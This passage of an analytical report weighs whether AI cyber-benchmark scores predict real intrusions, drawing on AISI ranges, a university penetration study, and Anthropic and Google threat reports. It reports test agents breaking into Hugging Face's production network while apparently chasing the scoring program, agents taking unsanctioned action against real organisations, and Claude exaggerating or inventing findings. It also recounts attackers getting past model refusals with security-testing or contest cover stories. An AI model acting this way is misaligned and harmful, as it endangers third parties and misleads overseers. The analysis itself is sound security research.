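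Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was better. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. A second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an organisation with industrial equipment, gives better evidence. The April version never completed it, while the newer one completed it in three of ten attempts.

Both ranges are easier than a real attack in important ways. The agent starts with access to the network, and the builders have arranged the flaws in a chain leading to the goal. There are no defenders, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

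The agents' budget of up to 100 million tokens is realistic, because most criminals could afford it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a full run at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

### A hardened network

AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security and no planted route to the goal, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Administrators have a separate workstation for sensitive tasks, and the machines run protective software. The agent must recover a scrambled copy of the main administrator's password for the research part of the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs.

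| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The Zero Energy result makes it much harder to argue that agents succeeded only because the test networks were full of obvious holes, which was a reasonable objection in April.

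Some features still made the range too easy. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though they had no login details. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates.

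Other features probably made Zero Energy harder to attack than a real network. It has no employees who reuse passwords and no forgotten old servers. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said it may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

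Haigh thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. But he says the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team, which Zero Energy did not have.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". This fairly describes the models' skill on this network, which a bigger budget or a human helper might improve. However, their success rate could be lower on a network that defenders are watching.

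### Agents and professionals on a university network

The most careful comparison on a live network is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, from December 2025. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for flaws in a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. They gave the same job to six existing agents and to ARTEMIS, an agent framework they had built. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model hands tasks to other models, and a separate component checks each finding before submitting it.

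The people had up to ten hours of active work, and the researchers counted only ARTEMIS's first ten hours. They scored each flaw on its technical difficulty and severity. A version of ARTEMIS that used a mixture of models came second overall, and one that used only GPT-5 came seventh.

| Agent | Share of reports that were valid | Live score | Place out of 15 | Cybench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
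| ARTEMIS, several models | 82% | 95.2 | 2nd | – |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 55% | 53.2 | 7th | 48.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 57% | 38.6 | 11th | – |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 57% | 23.6 | 14th | 35% |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 80% | 19.4 | 15th | 45.9% |

The last column allows a small but direct test of whether a CTF benchmark predicts live performance. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS and an older framework, CyAgent, scored almost the same on Cybench, but ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as much on the live network. CyAgent also did slightly better live with Claude Sonnet 4 than with GPT-5, although its Cybench score with Claude Sonnet 4 was 11 points lower. Three agents on one network are too small a sample to generalize from, but here Cybench scores did not reflect most of the differences in the agents' live performance.

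The researchers say ARTEMIS adds no hacking knowledge to a model but helps it plan and keep working across many machines. Cybench did not capture this benefit because its puzzles are short and name the target. The researchers also gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and with enough help it found all four. It could carry out the attacks but had often failed to notice where one was possible.

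Success on simulated networks can also fail to carry over to a live one. Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University had earlier tested models with Incalmo, a toolkit that turns a model's plans into attack commands. The models fully took over five of ten simulated networks and partly took over four more. On the live university network, Incalmo with GPT-5 found nothing, because its rigid plan stalled while it was still exploring. Anthropic had warned that some of Incalmo's tools were built for the research scenarios. The toolkit was at fault rather than the model, since ARTEMIS found six valid flaws with GPT-5.

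Most of the professionals submitted no false reports, but 18% of the reports from the best version of ARTEMIS were wrong, as were 45% of those from the GPT-5 version. ARTEMIS once reported a successful login when the website had sent it back to the login page. An extortionist could discard such a report after a quick check, but a gang running hundreds of agents might have many reports to check. A test that counts only captured flags does not measure this extra work. *From Controlled to the Wild* proposes scoring agents on the flaws they find that testers can validate, instead of on completed tasks.

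The headline price of $18 an hour was also for a weaker version of ARTEMIS, which came seventh, behind five of the ten professionals. The version that beat nine of them cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional.

The study's scoring rewarded difficult attacks, while a criminal would usually prefer an easy one. But the difficulty scoring didn't decide the ranking, since on severity alone the best version of ARTEMIS would still have come second and the GPT-5 version would have tied for seventh.

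A larger problem is that the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The study therefore shows that agents could find and exploit flaws in a real network in 2025, but not that they could have done so while staff were trying to stop them.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) argues that CTF benchmarks may systematically overestimate how well agents do in real engagements. It cites 71 cases of agents recalling flags from their training data, found in a comparison with live contests. It also reports that agents exploit fewer than 15% of real flaws, even when given a description of each one. That figure probably reflects older agents, since GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench.

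Bug-bounty programmes offer another check, because a company normally pays only after confirming that a flaw is real. One of the attackers in Anthropic's September report claimed to have received bounties. If the claim is true, some of that attacker's AI-assisted work held up on live systems. But a bounty hunter has permission to look for flaws and can stop after demonstrating one, so a payment doesn't show that the hunter could have moved through the company's network unnoticed.

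### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that they reached its production network, the live systems its customers depend on. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

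This was an accident rather than an experiment, but it avoids two weaknesses of the university study. Nobody had chosen Hugging Face's network as a suitable test, and its staff hadn't agreed to let the agents through. The incident is therefore the clearest evidence that agents' skills can carry over to a company's live systems.

Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber services, goes further and says the model "autonomously completed the cyber kill chain in the real world". That is true only if reaching the agents' own goal counts as the final step of the chain. The agents didn't extort Hugging Face, sell its data or try to spy on it for months.

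The incident also can't show how often such an attack would succeed. A developer has to disclose a break-in at another company, but it has less reason to report the real systems that its agents probed without getting in. Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed other cases in which agents under test reached real organisations, and the same selection bias affects those cases.

AISI also reported an incident. While it was comparing two ranges, using seven models over 122 runs, agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". A follow-up examined why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software or services that other people rely on. This is weaker evidence than the Hugging Face case that test skills carry over, because action directed at an organisation isn't necessarily a successful break-in.

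The agents in such tests often have advantages that a criminal lacks. Few gangs could pay for more than a thousand agents at once, although one agent on AISI's ranges costs at most a few hundred dollars. Developers and institutes often switch off a model's safeguards to measure its full ability. Ordinary customers can't do that, but determined ones can sometimes get around the safeguards. In the university study, Claude Code refused the job, while ARTEMIS used the same underlying model without refusals. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, and once they do, they will offer another way around safeguards.

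The agents also didn't have to stay hidden, keep their access or make money. How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days after the attack ended, so a spy who wanted to read a company's messages for a year would have failed. An extortionist might have had enough time to copy the data, and would have announced the theft anyway to demand payment.

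Criminals also have some advantages over these agents. They can choose a poorly protected victim, buy a working password and take over when an agent gets stuck.

### Defenders who respond

AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Zero Energy added automatic protection, but AISI doesn't seem to have published results from a test against a live security team.

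AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, from July 2026, tested whether attacks by AI models set off alarms. The models attacked a copy of the institute's research platform, which runs on rented cloud servers. The copy had the same detection systems as the real platform but no real users or data. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that a researcher shouldn't see.

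One model linked five steps into an attack that let an ordinary user reach other people's work. The attack cost less than £150 in model fees. AISI's engineers hadn't known about the weakness and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. More advanced monitoring flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other users' permissions. Nobody acted on the alerts during the attack, so the test doesn't show whether staff would have stopped the agent in time.

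*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) ran the same simulated attacks with and without a second AI agent defending the network. This defender could close security holes, watch for intruders and respond to them.

| Scenario | Attacker alone | With the best-performing defender |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, 6 machines | Captured every flag | Captured none |
| Larger network, 30 machines | Captured every flag | Captured none |
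| Military intelligence exercise | Took over all 16 machines | Took over none |
| Company exercise | Took over 11 of 13 machines | Took over 45% fewer machines, at a third of the speed |

The effect is large, but some of it comes from closing security holes rather than catching the intruder. On the first two networks, the defender started at the same time as the attacker, and each session lasted only an hour. One set-up also gave the defender full control of every machine. A real security team can seldom use that control so freely, because shutting down services disrupts the company's own staff. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which sells AI security tools and so benefits if AI defenders look effective.

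In the company exercise, a smaller AI model defended the network much less successfully than Claude Opus 4.6. It noticed the attacker ten times faster, but it failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. A company can therefore detect an attacker quickly and still lose its network if it responds poorly.

Sperisen and colleagues recommend testing AI against active defenders for this reason, but warn that such tests are expensive and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. For example, if a security team has a 5% chance each hour of finding and removing an intruder, an agent that needs *t* hours succeeds with probability 0.95^*t*. If each model took its median time on Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed about 45% of the time and GPT-6 Astra about 11%. Against a team with a 20% chance each hour,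 GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed only about 3% of the time.

Without defenders, both models scored 100%, so the range couldn't show the advantage of working faster, which could be large. On Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evasion, but a model that is no better at hiding can still be harder to catch if it finishes sooner. This assumes that a faster agent is no more conspicuous in any given hour, which may be wrong if it gains speed by trying many things at once.

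An attacker can profit even with a low success rate. At $168 per attempt, an agent that succeeded against only 5% of defended networks would cost about $3,400 in model fees per success, far less than many ransoms. The attacker would still need an initial foothold in each network, and every failed attempt would give defenders a chance to learn the attacker's methods and warn other companies.

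## The AI-run intrusions reported in 2025 against what the tests implied

In 2025, Anthropic and Google described attackers who had used AI in live operations. Both companies sell the models involved, and neither could compare these attackers with similar ones working without AI. But the Claude models available at the time had published test scores, so we can ask whether those scores gave a fair idea of what attackers would do with AI.

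### Extortion with a programming agent

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and then threatened to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions with a cover story about authorised security testing, a list of preferred methods and rules for ranking targets. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, helped with live break-ins, and extracted passwords and files. It also disguised a well-known tunnelling tool to hide it from Windows Defender, and suggested other ways to avoid detection when the first attempts failed.

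The AI also did much of the extortion work, which hacking tests leave out. It read victims' financial records to decide how much to demand and wrote ransom notes that quoted their budgets and staff numbers. For some victims it drew up a "profit plan" with alternatives, such as selling the data or blackmailing individual donors. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid, so the case shows that AI can prepare an extortion attempt but not that it makes one more profitable.

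### Ransomware from a seller with few skills

The same report describes a British ransomware seller who had, in Anthropic's words, "only basic coding skills". The seller had advertised on criminal forums since at least January 2025. A basic ransomware program cost $400, a kit with a control panel cost $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software cost $1,200.

Anthropic found that the programs used sound encryption and several techniques for getting past security software. It thinks the seller could not have written or repaired them without Claude. If so, this is a clear case of human uplift. But Anthropic reports no sales figures or victims. Buyers could also get ransomware elsewhere, so the programs may have added little to the number of attacks.

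The dates suggest that a model may contribute to harm before it scores highly on benchmarks. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so anything the seller had made with Claude by January came from an older model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved 17.5% of Cybench's tasks when Zhang and colleagues tested it. But Anthropic doesn't say how much of the January version Claude had written, and the programs became more sophisticated later in the year.

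### Malware that consults a model

Most attackers who use AI do so before or during a break-in. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described malware with AI built into it.

| Program | How it involves AI | Google's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Asks Google's Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software won't recognise it | Experimental |
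| PROMPTLOCK | Ransomware that asks a model to write scripts for searching, copying and encrypting files | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Asks a model for Windows commands that collect documents | Used in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Steals developers' login tokens, then uses AI tools already on the victim's computer to look for other secrets | Used in operations |
| FRUITSHELL | Contains text meant to mislead security products that use AI | Used in operations |

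Google found that PROMPTFLUX couldn't compromise a device. One version asked Gemini to rewrite all of the program's code every hour, but its author had disabled the function that would have installed the new code.

APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. Google had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation. PROMPTSTEAL prompted Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a freely downloadable model, to write commands that would record details of the computer and copy office documents into one folder. A programmer could have written those commands into the program in a few minutes. Using the model may have made the program harder to recognise, but it didn't supply a scarce skill.

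Google introduced these findings by saying that attackers no longer used AI only to be more productive, but in the same report it concluded that several state-backed groups had used Gemini for productivity and not for new capabilities. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) again described "productivity gains" in the last quarter of 2025.

In one of Google's cases, an attacker linked to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the attacker had already compromised, and Gemini declined. The attacker then claimed to be playing in a capture-the-flag contest, and Gemini gave information that could help exploit the system. The attacker later used the same excuse for questions about phishing and other attacks. At least some questions from a real intrusion can therefore pass for contest questions. This is modest evidence that intrusions and contests draw on the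 same knowledge, although Google doesn't say whether the advice worked.

### GTG-1002 phase by phase

Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) a week after Google's report. In mid-September, Anthropic had noticed suspicious use of Claude Code and traced it to a group it named GTG-1002, which it believes worked for the Chinese state. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

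The operators built a framework around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical jobs, passed them to several copies of Claude, tracked progress and moved the attack from one phase to the next. They told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. Each job looked legitimate on its own, so Claude did work that it might have refused if the purpose had been clear.

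| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the organisations, built the framework and deceived Claude about the purpose |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped systems and login methods at several organisations at once | Gave general direction |
| 3. Finding and exploiting flaws | Found flaws, wrote exploits, tested them and reported the results | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
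| 4. Stealing credentials and moving through the network | Collected passwords and certificates, then tried them on other systems | Reviewed the credentials and approved access to the most sensitive systems |
| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases, copied records and sorted them by intelligence value | Approved which data to take |
| 6. Documentation | Recorded the stolen credentials, the systems it had found and the progress of the attack | Probably passed the access to other teams |

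In Anthropic's example of the third phase, Claude worked for one to four hours. It found a flaw that let an outsider make the victim's server send requests on the outsider's behalf, wrote and tested an exploit for the flaw, used it to get in, and began listing internal systems. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the plan and approving the attack.

In an example of the fifth phase, Claude spent two to six hours on a database and a person spent five to 20 minutes. Claude logged in with stolen credentials, copied account details, created a hidden account for later use and sorted the results. Anthropic lists the human approval after Claude downloaded the data, so in this case the person may have decided only which of the stolen data the group kept.

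The group relied overwhelmingly on free tools that security testers use, such as network scanners and password crackers. It wrote its own code mostly to connect these tools to Claude.

Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported obtaining passwords that turned out not to work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. ARTEMIS had the same problem on the university network.

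Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. It says that in the August extortion case, by contrast, people were still very much in the loop. Yet Jacob Klein, the head of its threat intelligence team, said in August that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Both descriptions of the August case may be true, because an AI can carry out every step while a person directs it, but they show how loosely people call an attack autonomous.

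### What critics said about the report

Many security specialists were unimpressed by Anthropic's report. The most common complaint collected by The Stack, a technology news site, was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as server addresses and file fingerprints, that would let other organisations check whether the same group had attacked them. One consultant called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". A specialist who writes as djnn said that Anthropic hadn't named the tools the group used or said what kind of information it stole, and that outsiders could verify very little.

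Anthropic could have published more. Its August report gave the ransomware seller's website and email address, and its September 2026 report names the malicious programs that a Russia-linked group used. A campaign that relied on common free tools would leave fewer distinctive files, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't name the tools.

The evidence for blaming China is also thin. When Anthropic described a different Chinese group in August, it said the group worked in Chinese, used familiar methods and attacked targets in Vietnam that would interest the Chinese government. Anthropic expressed high confidence in linking GTG-1002 to China but published no comparable reasons. Security researcher The Grugq asked why Chinese hackers would need an American model if China was doing so well in AI. This objection is weaker because Google had also found hackers backed by the Chinese government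 using Gemini.

Other critics pointed to Anthropic's commercial interests. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta had released powerful models for anyone to download. Anthropic also benefits if customers believe its models can do the work of expert hackers and they need AI to defend themselves. According to The Stack, Anthropic's security chief claimed in 2024 that Claude Opus could find complex flaws in source code, but a researcher then pointed out that the model seemed to have invented the flaw it reported.

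In its summary of GTG-1002, Anthropic first said that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The next day, it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

The report partly answers the criticism. Anthropic says it told the affected organisations about the attacks and gave information to the authorities and industry partners, so some people may have received the details that the public did not. It also admits that it can see only how attackers use Claude. The report includes the invented passwords and the small number of successes, which a company that only wanted to advertise its product could have left out.

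Some specialists found the account plausible. Irregular considers the campaign consistent with its own test results, in which a model can give useful technical help if it has good software around it and people to guide it. Irregular tests Claude for Anthropic, so it isn't a neutral judge. A researcher at the security company Huntress found it interesting that attackers were using AI "to automate the boring stuff". In October, another security company, Volexity, had reported that a suspected Chinese group was using language models, and it did publish technical traces. Volexity's report doesn't confirm the GTG-1002 account, but it makes such a campaign less surprising.

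Anthropic's claims about which tasks the AI did are relatively certain, because it could read the group's exchanges with Claude. It had less evidence about how much the group did with other software, who employed the operators and how useful the stolen data was to them.

### Why "80 to 90 per cent" is not uplift

The report's most widely repeated figure is that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. That figure describes only how the group divided the work between people and Claude. Measuring uplift would require knowing what the group would have achieved without AI.

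When an AI does 85% of the work in an attack, the attackers' gain depends on how much of that work ordinary scripts could have done. Suppose the attack takes 100 hours of work, of which the AI does 85 and people do 15. If people would otherwise have had to do all 100 hours, the AI lets them attack almost seven times as many organisations in the same time. If scripts could have done 70 of the hours, people would have had to do only 30 without the AI, so it lets them attack twice as many. If scripts could have done 85, there is no gain.

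The speed of GTG-1002's requests is good evidence of automation, but it doesn't show how much of that automation was new. Anthropic cites the speed as proof that Claude was working autonomously. However, GTG-1002 made heavy use of free tools, and attackers were using network scanners that make thousands of requests without human help long before language models existed.

It's also unclear what the percentage measures. Anthropic based it on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity. In the full report the percentage covers "tactical" work, but in the summary it covers the whole campaign. In the two timed examples, people supplied only about 3 to 5% of the working time, if the shorter human times go with the shorter AI times. Anthropic puts people's share of the total effort at 10 to 20%, so it must have included other work or measured something besides time.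 It doesn't say whether it counted the weeks or months people may have spent building the framework.

Even an exact figure for the AI's share of the hours would do little to show which hours mattered. Picking a company that holds valuable secrets might take ten minutes but determine whether the whole operation is worthwhile. Checking the AI's false claims also takes time that an operation run by people wouldn't need.

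Klein said of the extortion case that one person could now do what might have taken a team. This is closer to a claim about uplift because it compares the attack with an alternative, but it is only his judgement of how many people the work would have needed. By September 2026, Anthropic was defining uplift as how much more harm an attacker did with AI than without, judged by speed, scale and depth. The 80 to 90% figure doesn't measure any of these.

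### The scores available at the time

Anthropic hasn't said which Claude models GTG-1002 used. The newest ones on sale when it detected the campaign were Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* and Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* give these results:

| Test | Model | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, at least one success in 30 attempts | Claude Opus 4.1 | 18 of 35 (51%) |
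| Cybench, at least one success in 30 attempts | Claude Opus 4 | 16 of 35 (46%) |
| Irregular's private challenges | Claude Opus 4 | 31 of 48 (65%) |
| Irregular's private challenges | Claude Sonnet 4 | 25 of 48 (52%) |

TakeOverBench, a website that tracks AI capabilities, lists lower Cybench scores of 38% for both Opus models and 35% for Sonnet 4, probably because it allows fewer attempts.

The written findings were more informative than the scores. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (July 2025) says that Opus 4 was much better than earlier models at multi-step attacks and at changing its approach when something failed, but that it had trouble sticking to a long plan when it met unexpected obstacles.

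Anthropic later made the warning look stronger than it had been. In November it wrote that its tests had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. The clearest basis for this claim is *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), which reports that the share of Cybench solved in ten attempts rose from 35.9% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 76.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September, about two weeks after Anthropic detected GTG-1002, so the group had begun its campaign with weaker models. Opus 4.1 solved only two more puzzles than Opus 4. Anthropic called the improvement incremental and ran only some of its cyber tests before releasing Opus 4.1.

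### What each position would have expected

Nobody seems to have published a forecast based on these scores that we can now check, so the table reconstructs what each position implied in August 2025. Hindsight makes it easier to interpret those positions generously.

| Position | What it implied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The scores say little about real attacks | Agents would do badly outside puzzles, and people would have to run the operation | Claude made false claims and few break-ins succeeded, but it did technical work in nearly every phase |
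| The scores give early warning | Attackers would soon use agents for steps that agents could do in tests | They did so within four months of the release of Claude 4 |
| Scores matter only within a model of the whole attack | AI would save labour on technical steps, while people kept the decisions that needed judgement | People made a few short decisions, but nobody measured how much labour this saved |

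The best evidence for treating the scores as a warning is that AI automated many of the technical steps in these intrusions. The models involved could solve only about half of Cybench even with many attempts, so anyone who waited for nearly perfect scores before worrying would have been too late.

GTG-1002's framework may explain why a mediocre score was enough. It broke a long attack into short, well-defined jobs, which made the work more like benchmark tasks. It also kept track of the attack's progress, which Irregular lists among the things models did badly by themselves. Without this help, an agent might well have failed at the whole operation. But skilled attackers can build such a framework, as this group did, and a model's score on short tasks then becomes more relevant to what they can achieve.

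The small number of successes is only weak evidence for the sceptics' view. If "a handful" means four, the group got into about 13% of its targets. That might be poor for a state hacking group, or it might be normal against large technology companies and government agencies, but there is no published success rate for such targets to compare it with. The count also includes only the intrusions Anthropic could confirm, and Anthropic may have ended some attacks early by banning the group's accounts as it found them over ten days.

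AI can help attackers a lot even if most of their attacks fail. Suppose a group could attack six organisations by hand and break into two, but with AI it attacks 30 and breaks into four. Its success rate falls from 33% to 13%, but it breaks into twice as many organisations. Whether anything like this happened depends on how many targets GTG-1002 could have attacked without Claude, which nobody outside the group knows.

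The sceptics had a stronger case about false reports. Counts of solved puzzles don't include them, so the Claude 4 scores did not indicate how much checking the operators would have to do.

Humans chose the targets, which also fits the sceptics' view, but this is weak evidence about what AI can do, because a spy agency would probably choose its own targets even if an AI could do it well. The extortionist in the August report left more of the choice to software, using Claude Code to scan the internet for organisations with weak remote access and then attacking some of those it found.

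## How long attackers take to adopt tools that have been demonstrated

The adoption lag is the time between the public demonstration of an offensive technique and its regular use by attackers. Spies were using AI agents in real operations within four months of the release of Claude 4, but attackers have taken years to adopt other techniques and have ignored some altogether. Because of this lag, a score may correctly predict attacks that come a year or two later.

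Suppose agents get much better at exploiting known flaws in 2024, and break-ins of that kind jump in 2026. An analyst who compares each year's scores with the same year's attacks will see no connection until 2026, but one who allows for a two-year lag will see it clearly. Almost any two rising lines will match if the analyst can choose the lag after seeing the data, so the lag has to be estimated from other evidence, such as how quickly attackers adopted earlier tools.

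### Two tools from before AI

The US National Security Agency secretly developed EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April 2017. The WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world on 12 May, 28 days later.

The exploit was free and ready to use. Unlike phishing, it let malicious software spread from one computer to the next without anyone opening an attachment. It often failed, but that matters little when the software tries thousands of machines. Microsoft had released a fix a month before the leak, so the attackers also relied on owners not having installed it.

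Criminals were much slower to take up Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that security testers use to control compromised machines and move between them. It went on sale in 2012. By 2016 it was being used by a gang of bank robbers, which researchers named Cobalt after the tool. It became standard among ransomware groups only around 2020. One of those groups was Conti, and the server addresses that its disgruntled affiliate published in 2021 were those of Cobalt Strike servers.

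A Cobalt Strike licence cost thousands of dollars a year and the seller vetted its customers, so most criminals needed a pirated copy. They also needed someone who knew how to run an intrusion by hand. But they probably delayed mainly because their old methods still worked. A gang that steals banking passwords from one computer at a time has little use for a tool that helps it move through a company's network. Cobalt Strike became more valuable when gangs began to extort whole companies.

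An attacker who already finds enough vulnerable systems with a conventional scanning program has little reason to pay for an AI model, because scanners are fast, reliable and cheap to run. Dropzone AI, which sells AI tools to defenders, discusses a honeypot, a decoy server that researchers set up to attract attackers and detect AI agents among them. Most of the honeypot's 12 million recorded interactions came from conventional scanners.

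### Google's findings during 2026

Google publishes a regular report on how attackers use AI, which makes it possible to follow one observer's findings over a year.

| Report | What Google found | How much ran without people |
|---|---|---|
| February | Faster research, phishing and programming, but no breakthrough capabilities | Attackers were interested in agents, but Google had no evidence that they were using one advertised on criminal markets |
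| May | "Industrial-scale" use of AI in attackers' work, and a zero-day that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI | More than before, but people still directed operations |
| September | A campaign that stole thousands of login credentials in under six hours | Agents ran the scanning, fixed problems and changed network addresses; Google had seen no fully autonomous pipeline used on real targets |
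| November | A system that finds and exploits flaws | Those two steps ran with no human involved, which Google called a first |

Chinese state hackers were already trying public agent software in late 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February that the group APT31 had posed to Gemini as a security researcher testing HexStrike, a set of tools that lets a model run hacking programs. It then had Gemini analyse the results of tests against particular American targets. By November, Google was seeing several kinds of attacker experimenting with HexStrike and similar frameworks.

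The change between September and November may look more sudden than it was. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* notes that the September report covered activity from the second quarter. Google also made its November discovery on a server that the attacker had left open to the internet, and might otherwise still be reporting that it had seen nothing of the kind.

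Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* describes how the system on that server, called exploit_agent, worked. When the makers of a popular web application announced a fix, the system compared the code before and after to find the flaw, then wrote and launched an exploit. The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for guessing passwords and removing other intruders' malware. Comments in one file were in Russian, and the victims' data suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

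This was a real operation, but its results are unclear. According to NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'*, Google didn't say how many organisations were affected or establish that an exploit written by the system had led to the theft. The operator called it "exploit_agent pilot", which suggests a trial. A single pilot is only the first sighting of a technique, and the adoption lag continues until attackers use it regularly.

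### What Google's "first" covers

Google claims that attackers automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws. Headlines went further, and Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, wrote as if AI had carried out the whole attack. Someone still had to build the system, pay for or steal access to the models, and decide what to do with the data.

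Google's publicity was also bolder than its forecast. Google introduced one of its security products in a piece titled *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks only in the next three to six months. Both statements concern the same November report.

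Google says the frameworks exploit simple flaws and the intrusions still rely on stolen passwords and unpatched systems. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, says attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues". Google also says the tools "trade stealth for velocity", leaving recognisable traces in network traffic and code. GPT-6 Astra's middling evasion scores also suggested a limited ability to avoid detection.

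Patched flaws are easier for a model than unknown ones. According to Google, as reported in NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, the attacker can concentrate on a few sources, such as the release notes and the code before and after the patch. A search for a zero-day has to cover far more. A test that supplies a description of the flaw, as CyberGym does, is therefore closer to what exploit_agent did than a test that asks for an unknown flaw, although exploit_agent had to work out the description itself.

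AI-written exploits also often fail. After the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of exploits that didn't work appeared online. Defenders had to check each one, and presumably so did attackers who wanted to use them.

Even a reliable system would gain an attacker little extra time against a typical organisation, because people can already exploit new flaws quickly. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes attackers using a flaw known as React2Shell within days of its disclosure in 2025. In Verizon's data, the median organisation took 43 days to fix a flaw that attackers were known to exploit. If that period began at disclosure, an attacker who was ready on day four would have 39 days to attack such an organisation, and one who was ready within minutes would have 43, about 10% more. The gain is proportionally much larger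 against a company that installs fixes within a week. Automation could also help attackers considerably if it let one person exploit dozens of flaws that nobody would have bothered to exploit by hand.

### ARTEX

Attackers adopted ARTEX almost as quickly as they had adopted EternalBlue. ARTEX is a free agent framework for security testing that a developer called Autumn-27 released in July 2026. An operator states a goal in ordinary language, and agents run the commands needed to reach it. The framework has no model of its own, so the operator connects it to one from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek.

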